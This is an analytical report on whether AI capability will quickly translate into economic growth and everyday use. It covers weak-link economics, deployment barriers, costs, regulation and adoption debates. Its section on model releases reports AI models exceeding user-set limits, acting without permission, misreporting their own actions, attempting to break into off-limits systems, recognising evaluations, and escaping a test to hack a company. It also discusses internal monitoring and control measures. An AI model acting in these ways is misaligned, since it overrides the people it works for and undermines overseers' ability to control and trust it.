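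Total spending can also be a poor measure of what AI does for a family. Conversable Economist notes that AI might speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and perhaps give people several more decades of healthy life. Drug trials would delay this benefit, but a family whose grandmother lived to meet her great-grandchildren would still care more about that than about a few extra percentage points of output.

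### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

Weak links limit the value of thinking, however much of it AI can do. A separate argument is that better thinking can improve results only so much, even on tasks that consist entirely of thought.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Noahpinion, makes this case by comparing gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing changes little. Chollet does not think individual people have reached this limit, and he expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. But he thinks people can already get much of the same benefit from notebooks, computers and other tools.

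Narayanan and Kapoor make a more testable version of this argument. They argue that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because chance decides part of the outcome. For example, no forecaster can do better than 50% on a fair coin. They believe trained people are already close to the limit in many fields, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting events such as elections. A long, public record of AI forecasts that clearly beat those of the best human teams would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had misjudged the limit.

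Sosin emphasises missing facts. In his view, reasoning fills the gaps between things people already know. It works extremely well in mathematics, programming and most office administration, where the gaps are regular and a person can check the answer. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to run the experiment. In some of these systems, tiny measurement errors grow into large prediction errors, so even much more data may not help much.

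AI's recent successes are concentrated in mathematics and code, which fits this account fairly well. But we would see the same pattern if AI had succeeded first in the fields where it is easiest to practise. Protein folding was a messy problem about the physical world, and the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict it. Nobody can tell in advance which other messy problems are beyond prediction.

Smith replies that AI can be extremely useful without being much smarter than people, because companies can copy it, whereas the number of people depends on birth rates, which are falling in most countries.

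The ability to run many copies of an AI is a better reply to Chollet's argument than to Jones's. A million extra diagnosticians could examine every boiler in the country, but someone would still have to do the repairs. In the weak-link equation, copies increase X, the amount of thinking available, and if σ is low, most of the benefit comes from the first doubling. The same is true of making the AI cleverer. Whether intelligence has diminishing returns therefore hardly matters for total output when σ is low, but it becomes important when σ is close to one.

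Smith also argues that AI could make physical work itself more productive. He describes Zeiss, the German company that makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Its methods consist of countless small tricks spread among its employees, and nobody could write them all down. Smith suggests that AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors in a factory and test improvements quickly. American firms might catch up with Chinese ones in refining rare earth metals this way, he says. The idea is promising, but Smith offers no evidence yet that a factory has done it.

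### What robots would change

Robots could remove some weak links by doing tasks that software can't. If AI took over cognitive labour and robots took over all other labour, together they would do work that accounts for about two-thirds of national income. With other inputs fixed, the weak-link formula implies that output would rise by 60% if σ is 0.3 and triple if σ is 0.5.

But other inputs would not stay fixed, because robots could build factories, power stations and more robots. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" in this way, and growth typically speeds up. The supply of workers would no longer limit growth, although land, energy and raw materials still would.

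The main dispute is about dates. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030, largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about then, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, robots now mainly need more data, more computing power and fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's favourite comparison, however, is driverless cars, which are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them.

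Driving is only one task, and a robot that learns many tasks could improve faster than self-driving cars did. But in the four years before 2030, robots that can do a task in a laboratory would have to become cheap and reliable, and factories would have to make them in large numbers. The date therefore seems far too early for the whole economy, even if some warehouses use many robots by then.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will surpass people at any of these tasks that growth requires. People might still care for patients with dementia, but the economy could grow without automating that work.

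This may be true of growth, but much less so of daily life. A family with a sick parent needs someone to sit with her at night, however fast the economy is growing. If most people still have other well-paid jobs, that care becomes more expensive relative to everything else, by Baumol's logic. If robots have taken those jobs, more people may want to work as carers, and the family could find one more easily than today.

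## What stands between a capable AI system and its use

AI can already do a good deal of paperwork. If a hospital bills a family twice for the same scan, correcting the mistake takes a form, several emails and an afternoon on hold. An AI agent that can operate a computer could handle most of that. But before it saves the family any time, its developer has to release it and find enough computing power to run it at a reasonable price. The hospital and the insurer also have to accept its messages, the law has to allow this, and the family has to want to use it. Better AI would lower some of these barriers and raise others.

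### Release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached a level of cybersecurity ability the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

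OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, on 3 September, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, so a safeguard against hackers could interrupt an agent handling a billing dispute.

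OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. An agent like that might pay a family's hospital bill to close the matter without telling them.

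About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI therefore tightened its default restrictions and acknowledges that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

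More capable AI is unlikely to remove this barrier, because a model that can do more can also do more harm. Models also don't reliably behave better as they become more capable. In one of OpenAI's tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, but the later GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at respecting limits. Testing is getting harder too. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was evaluating it, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release if models can tell a test from real use.

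Still, these delays lasted weeks or months, a very small part of a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last decades. The remaining restrictions mostly concern hacking, which few households would want an AI to do.

### Use inside the developer

Developers can put a model to work before anyone else has access to it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

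Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace. A formula from computing called Amdahl's law shows why both findings can be true:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/S)

Here p is the share of working time that AI affects, and S is how many times faster it makes that part. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work instantly. This is a rough guide, because a share of research is not necessarily a share of time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead.

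In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive guessed that coding models made the company's work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. By the formula, tripling the speed of a quarter of the work would make the whole only 20% faster, because the steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain.

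AI research could speed up much more than this before the public saw much benefit. A laboratory that uses its own model doesn't have to negotiate a contract or win a customer's trust, and its engineers can fix whatever goes wrong. It also decides how much of its computing power goes to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that amount for Anthropic from documents the company published before selling shares to the public.

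| Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2025 ($ billion) | First half of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Customers accounted for 27% of the total in 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, although the company served far more of them.

Faster research can also widen the gap between the AI a developer uses internally and the AI available to the public, even if each model takes no longer to reach the public. Suppose a company uses every model internally for six months before release, and the length of the tasks its models can finish doubles every four months. The public's best model can then finish tasks about a third as long as the company's best model can. If AI speeds up research so that task length doubles every two months, the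 same six-month delay means the public's best model can finish tasks only an eighth as long.

Companies have a strong commercial reason not to wait that long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But a company might accept the lost revenue if it expected private use to put it far ahead of its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He writes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

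Researchers who study how AI companies use their own models internally conclude that oversight must begin before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, argued that a company could automate much of its AI research while governments and the public knew little about it. They proposed that developers set rules for who may use a powerful model internally and for what, monitor the model for deceptive behaviour, and share information about it with governments and other selected outsiders.

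Companies have since taken some steps in this direction. Infobae reports that OpenAI applies safeguards to its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra and that, before expanding that use, it built Control Room, a system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Astra was the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These arrangements are mostly voluntary, so outsiders still depend heavily on what the developers choose to tell them.

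### Computing power and price

A company that wants to serve everyone may not have enough computing power to do so. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so this year's supply depends on how much demand it expected last year.

Amodei explained to Patel why he does not order as much computing power as possible. At the start of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year, and it had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if he ordered enough computing power for that and revenue came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He was fairly confident about how fast AI would improve but much less confident about how fast customers would adopt it, so he bought less. Expecting slow adoption can therefore help cause it, by limiting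 the computing power available to customers.

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The hardware for these deals needs electricity, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Bengio and colleagues list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

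The price that matters to a user is the price of a finished job, which includes failed attempts and the time spent checking them:

cost per finished job = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an agent charges $2 to prepare a complaint about a bill, and an office worker paid $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt. If an attempt fails, she starts again.

| | Attempt | Check | Success rate | Cost per finished job |
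|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 | $10 | 50% | $24 |
| Computing becomes free | $0 | $10 | 50% | $20 |
| The model becomes more reliable | $2 | $10 | 90% | $13 |

Free computing saves $4, while better reliability saves almost $11. If she trusted the reliable model enough to stop checking, a job would cost about $2, but about one complaint in ten would go out with a mistake.

Prices have fallen quickly. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026. The cost of a whole task can fall faster than the price of text. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI cut its main charges for Astra by 20% with GPT-6.2, while the cost of each task on one test of professional work fell by more than two-thirds, by OpenAI's own measurements. Task costs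 fell further than the charges partly because the new model finishes a job with less text.

Total bills can still rise, because an agent that works for hours processes far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of its cost. For households, the best service can be a luxury. OpenAI offers its fastest mode for GPT-6.2 Astra only on a $500 monthly plan, which adds up to $6,000 a year, or nearly 8% of the budget of a family that spends $77,000.

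More capable AI would make price less of a barrier, because it would fail less often and generate less unnecessary text. It would do less to ease the shortage of computing power, because a better model makes more jobs worth handing over, and demand could grow faster than anyone can build data centres.

### Getting into an organisation

Even a cheap and reliable agent needs a hospital's permission to look at a patient's account. Organisations control access to their systems for good reasons, and they designed their procedures for human users.

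Amodei, whose company sells Claude Code, told Patel that a programmer at a small start-up can begin using it almost at once, while a large company that sells food may take many months longer. The large company's lawyers have to review the contract, and the product has to pass security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to understand why they should spend perhaps $50 million on it, then explain this to managers two levels below and plan how 3,000 developers will get access. After that, someone has to change security permissions and ask the AI to rewrite old software that gets in the way.

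Some customers now want the product so much that they take shortcuts in their purchasing rules. Amodei summed up the pattern as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center". He allowed that it could take five years, but doubted it. As a seller, he has reason to play down obstacles to sales, so his account is good evidence that they exist but weaker evidence that the delays they cause are short.

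The executives and consultants Emily Peck interviewed for Axios in November were less optimistic (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026). One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had achieved. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on workplaces, said that at almost every company, some employees report being more productive, but the organisation as a whole sees no result. AI has made writing code faster but has not helped anyone decide what to do with the code.

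Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that fear of liability also stops projects. Banks worry about hackers, and about having to pay if a rogue agent uses a customer's account to buy something she doesn't want. Hornby's firm sells help with this kind of change, so he may exaggerate how much help companies need. A broader survey is consistent with his account. In the first half of 2026, 55% of 820 decision-makers named reliability as the main challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*.

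Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire on the job and rarely write down. A clerk who has handled complaints for ten years knows which insurers accept an emailed form and which lose it. Patel said his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He rated AI models perhaps seven out of ten at choosing the best clips from an interview, but he could not coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hired people.

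Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model could read all the previous interviews, the audience's comments and the edit history. He thought that in one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience. This seems most plausible for jobs that leave good records. Programming is one, because most of what a new programmer must learn is already in the code, and AI advanced quickly there. But the clerk's knowledge of the insurers may be unrecorded until somebody asks her about it.

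More capable AI would remove part of the organisational barrier. It could prepare compliance documents, adapt old software and learn a firm's habits from its files. It would also need less checking, and Patel suspects that people often blame slow adoption when the real problem is what AI still can't do. But managers would still have to decide who pays for its mistakes and whether to give it access to, for example, a hospital's records. Some will wait until a competitor has tried it first.

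### Law and costly mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes do most harm. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they wrote in 2025 that AI agents worked only where errors had minor consequences, and noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. A flight booked to the wrong city can ruin a holiday, which is much worse than losing a minute to a bad draft. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but people still have reason to be careful when they can't easily undo a mistake.

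Epic, a company that makes software for medical records, built a tool to warn doctors early of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and other providers had installed it since 2017, but a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that it performed poorly.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers tested it using only information from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. The tool seems to have relied on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as the tests the doctor had ordered. It could therefore look accurate on past records but be useless when a doctor most needed a warning.

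The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for caution better than their prediction of slow spread. The tool reached hospitals quickly. It did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, and hospitals did not have to report its failures to any central body. If nobody checks a technology, it can spread quickly even in a dangerous field, and patients may gain nothing from it.

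A better tool can save lives. Researchers compared more than 6,000 admissions at two emergency departments in San Diego before and after doctors began to use COMPOSER, a different sepsis system. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 60 deaths a year. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. Even so, it shows why a rule that kept out all such tools would also lead to deaths.

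Proof is hard to get because AI changes while researchers study it. A hospital may update a sepsis algorithm every week (Stanford Medicine, 2025), so the version being tested may no longer exist by the end of an ordinary clinical trial. A tool can also become less accurate without any update, for example if a hospital starts to admit older patients than those in the tool's training data. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, counts this problem, known as performance drift, among the added risks of AI.

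American law treats medical AI unevenly. The FDA reviews some algorithms that diagnose or treat disease, but not administrative software or many of the systems that advise doctors. Stanford Medicine warns that a chatbot offering mental health support can reach millions of people without proof that it is safe or effective. This helps explain why a person may get medical advice from a chatbot years before her hospital lets an AI change her treatment.

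The way insurers pay hospitals can also discourage useful AI. Mark Sendak, Freya Gulamali and Suresh Balu, whose team has used AI to identify patients at high risk of sepsis, point out that many hospitals earn a fee for each treatment. If AI keeps people healthier and they need fewer procedures, the hospital loses income. A more capable system would reduce the need for treatment further, so the hospital would lose more. Under contracts that reward good results, the same tool could pay for itself.

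Better AI would make fewer mistakes, which would weaken one reason for caution. But it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and evidence gathered on one version may not apply to the next. Some limits don't depend on how competent the AI is. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can't fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society should not allow this.

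Governments can speed up approvals when people want them to, as in an emergency, but getting a product to everyone who needs it is harder. Amodei reminded Patel that COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in about a year and a half. Polio vaccines have existed for decades, and health workers are still trying to reach the last children in the most remote places.

### Whether people want it

A family that has been billed twice may prefer to phone the company themselves, because setting up an AI agent and learning what to trust it with takes time. If this takes five hours and the agent saves ten minutes a week, the family needs thirty weeks to make up that time. A shopkeeper who saves half an hour a day on invoices makes up the same five hours in ten working days. Household chores are mostly short and varied, so people have less reason to learn a tool for them than for a job they repeat all day.

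Better AI can greatly reduce how much users have to learn. Use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models rose with GPT-5 without users having to take a course. An agent that notices the second charge and asks whether to dispute it would require hardly any learning.

People may not want what a capable AI system offers. Some enjoy cooking and have no use for a machine that plans their meals, and others would rather discuss a diagnosis with a doctor they know. Amodei told Patel that even a country of geniuses in a data centre would not be "an infinitely compelling product". Distrust can also keep people from using AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A parent who read about this might refuse to give any agent her bank password, even if newer models behave much better. Bengio and colleagues warn that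 such malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption.

AI companies design many of their best products for paying professionals. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra for financial models, scientific work, slides and spreadsheets. Many families may therefore benefit from AI first through organisations they already deal with. If a hospital's billing department used AI to catch duplicate charges, a family would never receive the wrong bill and wouldn't have to learn to use AI. But the hospital gains less than the family does from finding an overcharge, so it may try other uses of AI first.

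## The case that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Many people who expect AI to change daily life soon after it becomes capable think organizations could take on a sufficiently capable AI much as they take on a new employee. A hospital may need years to fit an AI agent into its billing department, but it can take on a new clerk in a few weeks. Others point out that bold users don't wait for their institutions, and some expect AI to build the robots that physical work requires.

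### The skilled immigrant

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AGI could join an economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do, even though new technologies take a long time to do so. A company doesn't need to redesign its offices for an engineer who has just moved from Lagos, because she can read the manuals, ask her colleagues questions and work out what needs doing.

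Forecasts of how fast AI will spread depend on which past cases the forecaster starts from. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* starts from earlier economic revolutions and predicts that AI will take decades, because farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. A commenter on the post agrees that decades is the natural forecast for a new technology, but argues that someone who thinks of AI as an educated immigrant would expect years.

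Byrnes believes many economists miss this because they have separate intuitions about labour and capital. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a critic asked where the demand for so much extra output would come from. Byrnes replied that a growing human population raises both production and demand, and that a growing population of AGIs would do the same. A commenter objected that people buy films and dinners for their own sake, while an AI does not. Byrnes answered that AIs could spend money on ambitious projects such as curing cancer, much as Jeff Bezos spends his on rockets. This answers the objection about demand, but it also means an economy of AIs could grow enormously while producing little that households buy.

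Real immigrants cannot always use their skills right away. A doctor who trained abroad usually has to repeat part of her training before she can practise in the United States. Large numbers of immigrants also take longer to absorb. Between 1990 and 1994, immigrants from the former Soviet Union increased Israel's population by 12% (Friedberg, 2001, *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*). Many were engineers, doctors or other professionals, and many at first took jobs well below their training. Even a delay of a few years is far shorter than the four decades that a typical technology took to reach a new country.

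Unlike an immigrant, an AGI would also have no hands and could not hold a nursing licence. Nobody could sue it for a mistake, so a person or company would have to accept the liability. The comparison is therefore most convincing for work that companies already give to remote contractors, such as bookkeeping or programming, and least convincing for the care, repairs and building that households most depend on.

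### Whether diffusion is an excuse

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the immigrant comparison, calling talk of slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks AI still can't do most of the work, and that this is why companies don't use it more widely.

Patel argues that AI labour should be easier to take on than a person. An AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a company that had tested one AI could run more copies of it. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel reasons that they would be buying AI labour on a huge scale if AI systems were as capable as people.

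He illustrates the missing ability with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a worker makes perhaps a hundred such small judgements a day. Training a model for every one would not be worthwhile, whereas a person learns to make them on the job.

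Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation and AI at the Wharton School, has replied that organisations run on unwritten knowledge. In a passage Downes quotes, Mollick says companies need their own research and development to turn individual gains from AI into gains for the organisation. Most have left such work to consultants and software vendors. Employees who find good uses for AI may also keep quiet about them if managers have threatened to punish improper use.

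Willison (2026) quotes the software executive Will Larson on a related difficulty. A useful AI project requires someone who understands the problem, someone who knows the AI tools and someone who can sort out ordinary IT trouble. One person may fill all three roles at a young company, but a large company needs three departments to fill them.

Patel and Mollick disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. New employees don't know a company's unwritten rules either, but they learn most of them within months. If AI could learn them the same way, Mollick's obstacle would delay a company by months, and if it can't, Patel is right that AI lacks an ability. Even an AI that learned perfectly would face other obstacles. It couldn't learn a trick that a frightened employee hides from it, or give itself access to a rival department's files.

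Amodei's position is between theirs. He told Patel that there are two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and a later one in how far they spread through the economy, which is why he expects "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". His main evidence is the tenfold yearly growth of Anthropic's revenue. He guessed that even a far more capable AI might increase revenue three- to tenfold a year. That growth would be extraordinary for a large company, but AI would still take some time to reach most of the economy.

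Amodei and Patel also disagree about whether AI has to learn on the job. Amodei thinks a model's broad training may be enough to earn trillions of dollars when combined with the million or so words of documents it can read before starting a task, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He also sees a good chance that developers will solve continual learning, the ability of a single model to keep learning from experience, within a year or two. Patel expects continual learning to take another five to ten years to reach a human level, though he is less willing than Amodei to accept diffusion as an explanation.

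Amodei firmly rejected the idea that AGI already exists and that slow diffusion is hiding it. He said everyone in Washington would know if it existed, though "people in rural parts might not". So even Amodei, who expects very fast adoption, accepts that some people could fail to notice AGI's arrival.

### The revenue test

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put the revenue of AI laboratories at about one ten-thousandth of that. He concluded from this that the models were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

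The gap between AI companies' revenue and knowledge workers' pay was large, but about a tenth of what Patel said. OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 was just over $20 billion, according to its chief financial officer, and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is about 1,000 times the two companies' combined $29 billion. For the gap to be 10,000 times, as Patel said, knowledge workers would have to earn $290 trillion, more than twice the world's output.

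By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of roughly $135 billion a year, about 0.45% of $30 trillion. This total is less certain because Axios relied on unnamed sources for OpenAI's share, nearly $70 billion, and Reuters relied on one unnamed source for Anthropic's, which was above $65 billion at the end of July.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI can do, because it also depends on the price:

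revenue = total pay × share of the work AI does × AI's price as a share of human pay

The table applies this formula to the two companies. It assumes that all their revenue comes from knowledge work and excludes every other AI company.

| AI's price compared with human pay for the same work | Implied share of knowledge work, end of 2025 | Implied share of knowledge work, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
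| The same | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| One-tenth | 1% | 4.5% |
| One-hundredth | 10% | 45% |

The last row shows how misleading revenue could become if competition keeps prices low. It is not an estimate, since AI plainly did not do 45% of knowledge work in 2026. An AI that did every knowledge worker's job at a hundredth of the pay would earn $300 billion a year, and Patel's test would still show a hundredfold gap.

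The test shows that customers were not paying anything close to human wages for AI to do a large share of knowledge work, but not why. AI may have failed at the work, the customers' lawyers may have objected, or the customers may not have tried it. The increase since 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because the models improved while more people learned to use them.

Patel's revenue forecast, however, now looks too cautious. He wrote in December 2025 that by 2030 the models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year but would not have automated all knowledge work. One more doubling would take the reported revenue past $200 billion, perhaps years ahead of his date. His prediction about knowledge work remains open.

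### Holding the model fixed

One way to separate missing capability from slow diffusion is to imagine that every developer stopped releasing new models tomorrow. If the benefit to users stopped growing within a few months, capability would have been the main limit. If it kept growing for ten years as firms changed their procedures and governments changed their rules, slow diffusion would have been holding it back.

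A single company could run a smaller version of this experiment. Suppose an insurer installs a model that saves its staff 100 hours a week in the first month, and keeps the same model for two years. By then it saves 180 hours a week. The extra 80 hours must come from staff using it better, since the model hasn't changed. The insurer then installs a newer model, and the saving jumps to 300 hours a week.

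The newer model may not account for the whole 120-hour jump by itself. Suppose a similar insurer that has never used AI installs the same new model and saves only 150 hours in its first month. The new model then saves a beginner 50 more hours than the old one, but saves an experienced company 120 more. The other 70 hours come from the combination of a better model and two years of practice. Capability and diffusion can each increase the value of the other, so it may be impossible to say which one explains everything.

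Researchers would need to measure finished work, not just ask people how productive they feel. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them more productive, but they got about 20% less done. Open-weight models, which users can download and keep, would suit a long study best because their developers can't change or withdraw them halfway through.

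Nobody appears to have studied this across a whole economy, but there is some related evidence. Few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Earlier models could already reason at length, so poor product design and habit had held back their use, although GPT-5 was also a better model.

By Anthropic's own rating, however, Claude led almost none of the company's research in February 2026. Slow adoption can hardly explain that, because Anthropic makes and sells Claude. The share of research led by Claude rose to about a quarter by August, probably in large part because the models improved. Patel's explanation therefore seems stronger for complex research, and Narayanan and Kapoor's for the ordinary use of tools that already work.

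### The boldest users set the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly in the next two to ten years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, even though the boldest will determine how fast it spreads.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples were prediction tools from the 2010s, such as software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. To install a prediction tool, a hospital might have to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists and train its doctors. A doctor can use a chatbot without any of this, by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether anything looks dangerous, whatever the hospital's official policy is. The group expects AI to spread quickly because it is general enough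 to fit into a job the way a junior colleague would.

As evidence, AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In an American Medical Association survey from about the same time, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The difference suggests that the results depend heavily on what was asked and who answered. Both surveys show that some doctors started using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals to adopt them.

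The group's most vivid example is Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. xAI took it down briefly, and afterwards millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. So a shocking failure does not always drive users away. But most of these users had little to lose from a wrong answer, so the example is weak evidence about whether a hospital would let an AI set drug doses without a doctor.

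Early adopters of a technology push competitors to adopt it quickly when they can take those competitors' customers, as Amazon did with Barnes & Noble. Schools and hospitals face less of this pressure because a new rival usually needs a licence, a building and staff before it can open. Cities face less of it too, because people can't move house every time a neighbouring city is quicker to approve AI-designed flats. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect AI to spread quickly in software, shopping and media, but a weaker one for much of the rest of daily life.

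AI Futures Project also objects to judging AI by how many hours people use it. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. Several news outlets reported in 2025 that American tariffs might have been set this way, which the government denies. The objection is sound either way, because a policy that AI helped write could raise the price of shoes for a family that has never used a chatbot.

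The most important users in the group's forecast are AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers could use AI to build much better AI, then use that to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Even if this is correct, the gap between AI's capabilities and its effect on daily life would widen at first, because a superintelligence could exist inside a company for months or years while life outside stayed the same. The group concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

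oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, separates two claims that the word "abnormal" can run together. AI might change society in a way no earlier technology did and still do so slowly. If so, the immigrant comparison could be right about what AI is, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how long people will wait.

### Learning to drive and proving it

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the two decades spent developing self-driving cars as evidence that there is a limit to how fast real-world learning can happen. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so any limit must allow much faster learning than Waymo managed. The group thinks self-driving systems were slow to develop because they learned too little from each example, a weakness that better AI may not share.

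The reply is convincing about learning, although a teenager also brings sixteen years of practice at moving around and judging what other people will do. It doesn't address the time needed for proof. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal accident per 80 million miles. If a self-driving system were exactly as dangerous, the chance of seeing no fatal accidents in n miles would be

P = e^(−n/80,000,000).

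To bring this chance below 5%, n has to be at least three times 80 million, or about 240 million miles. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 48 years, while 10,000 cars would take less than six months. If regulators insist on this kind of evidence, a smarter system still has to drive those miles, and it can do so quickly only if they first allow thousands of cars on the road.

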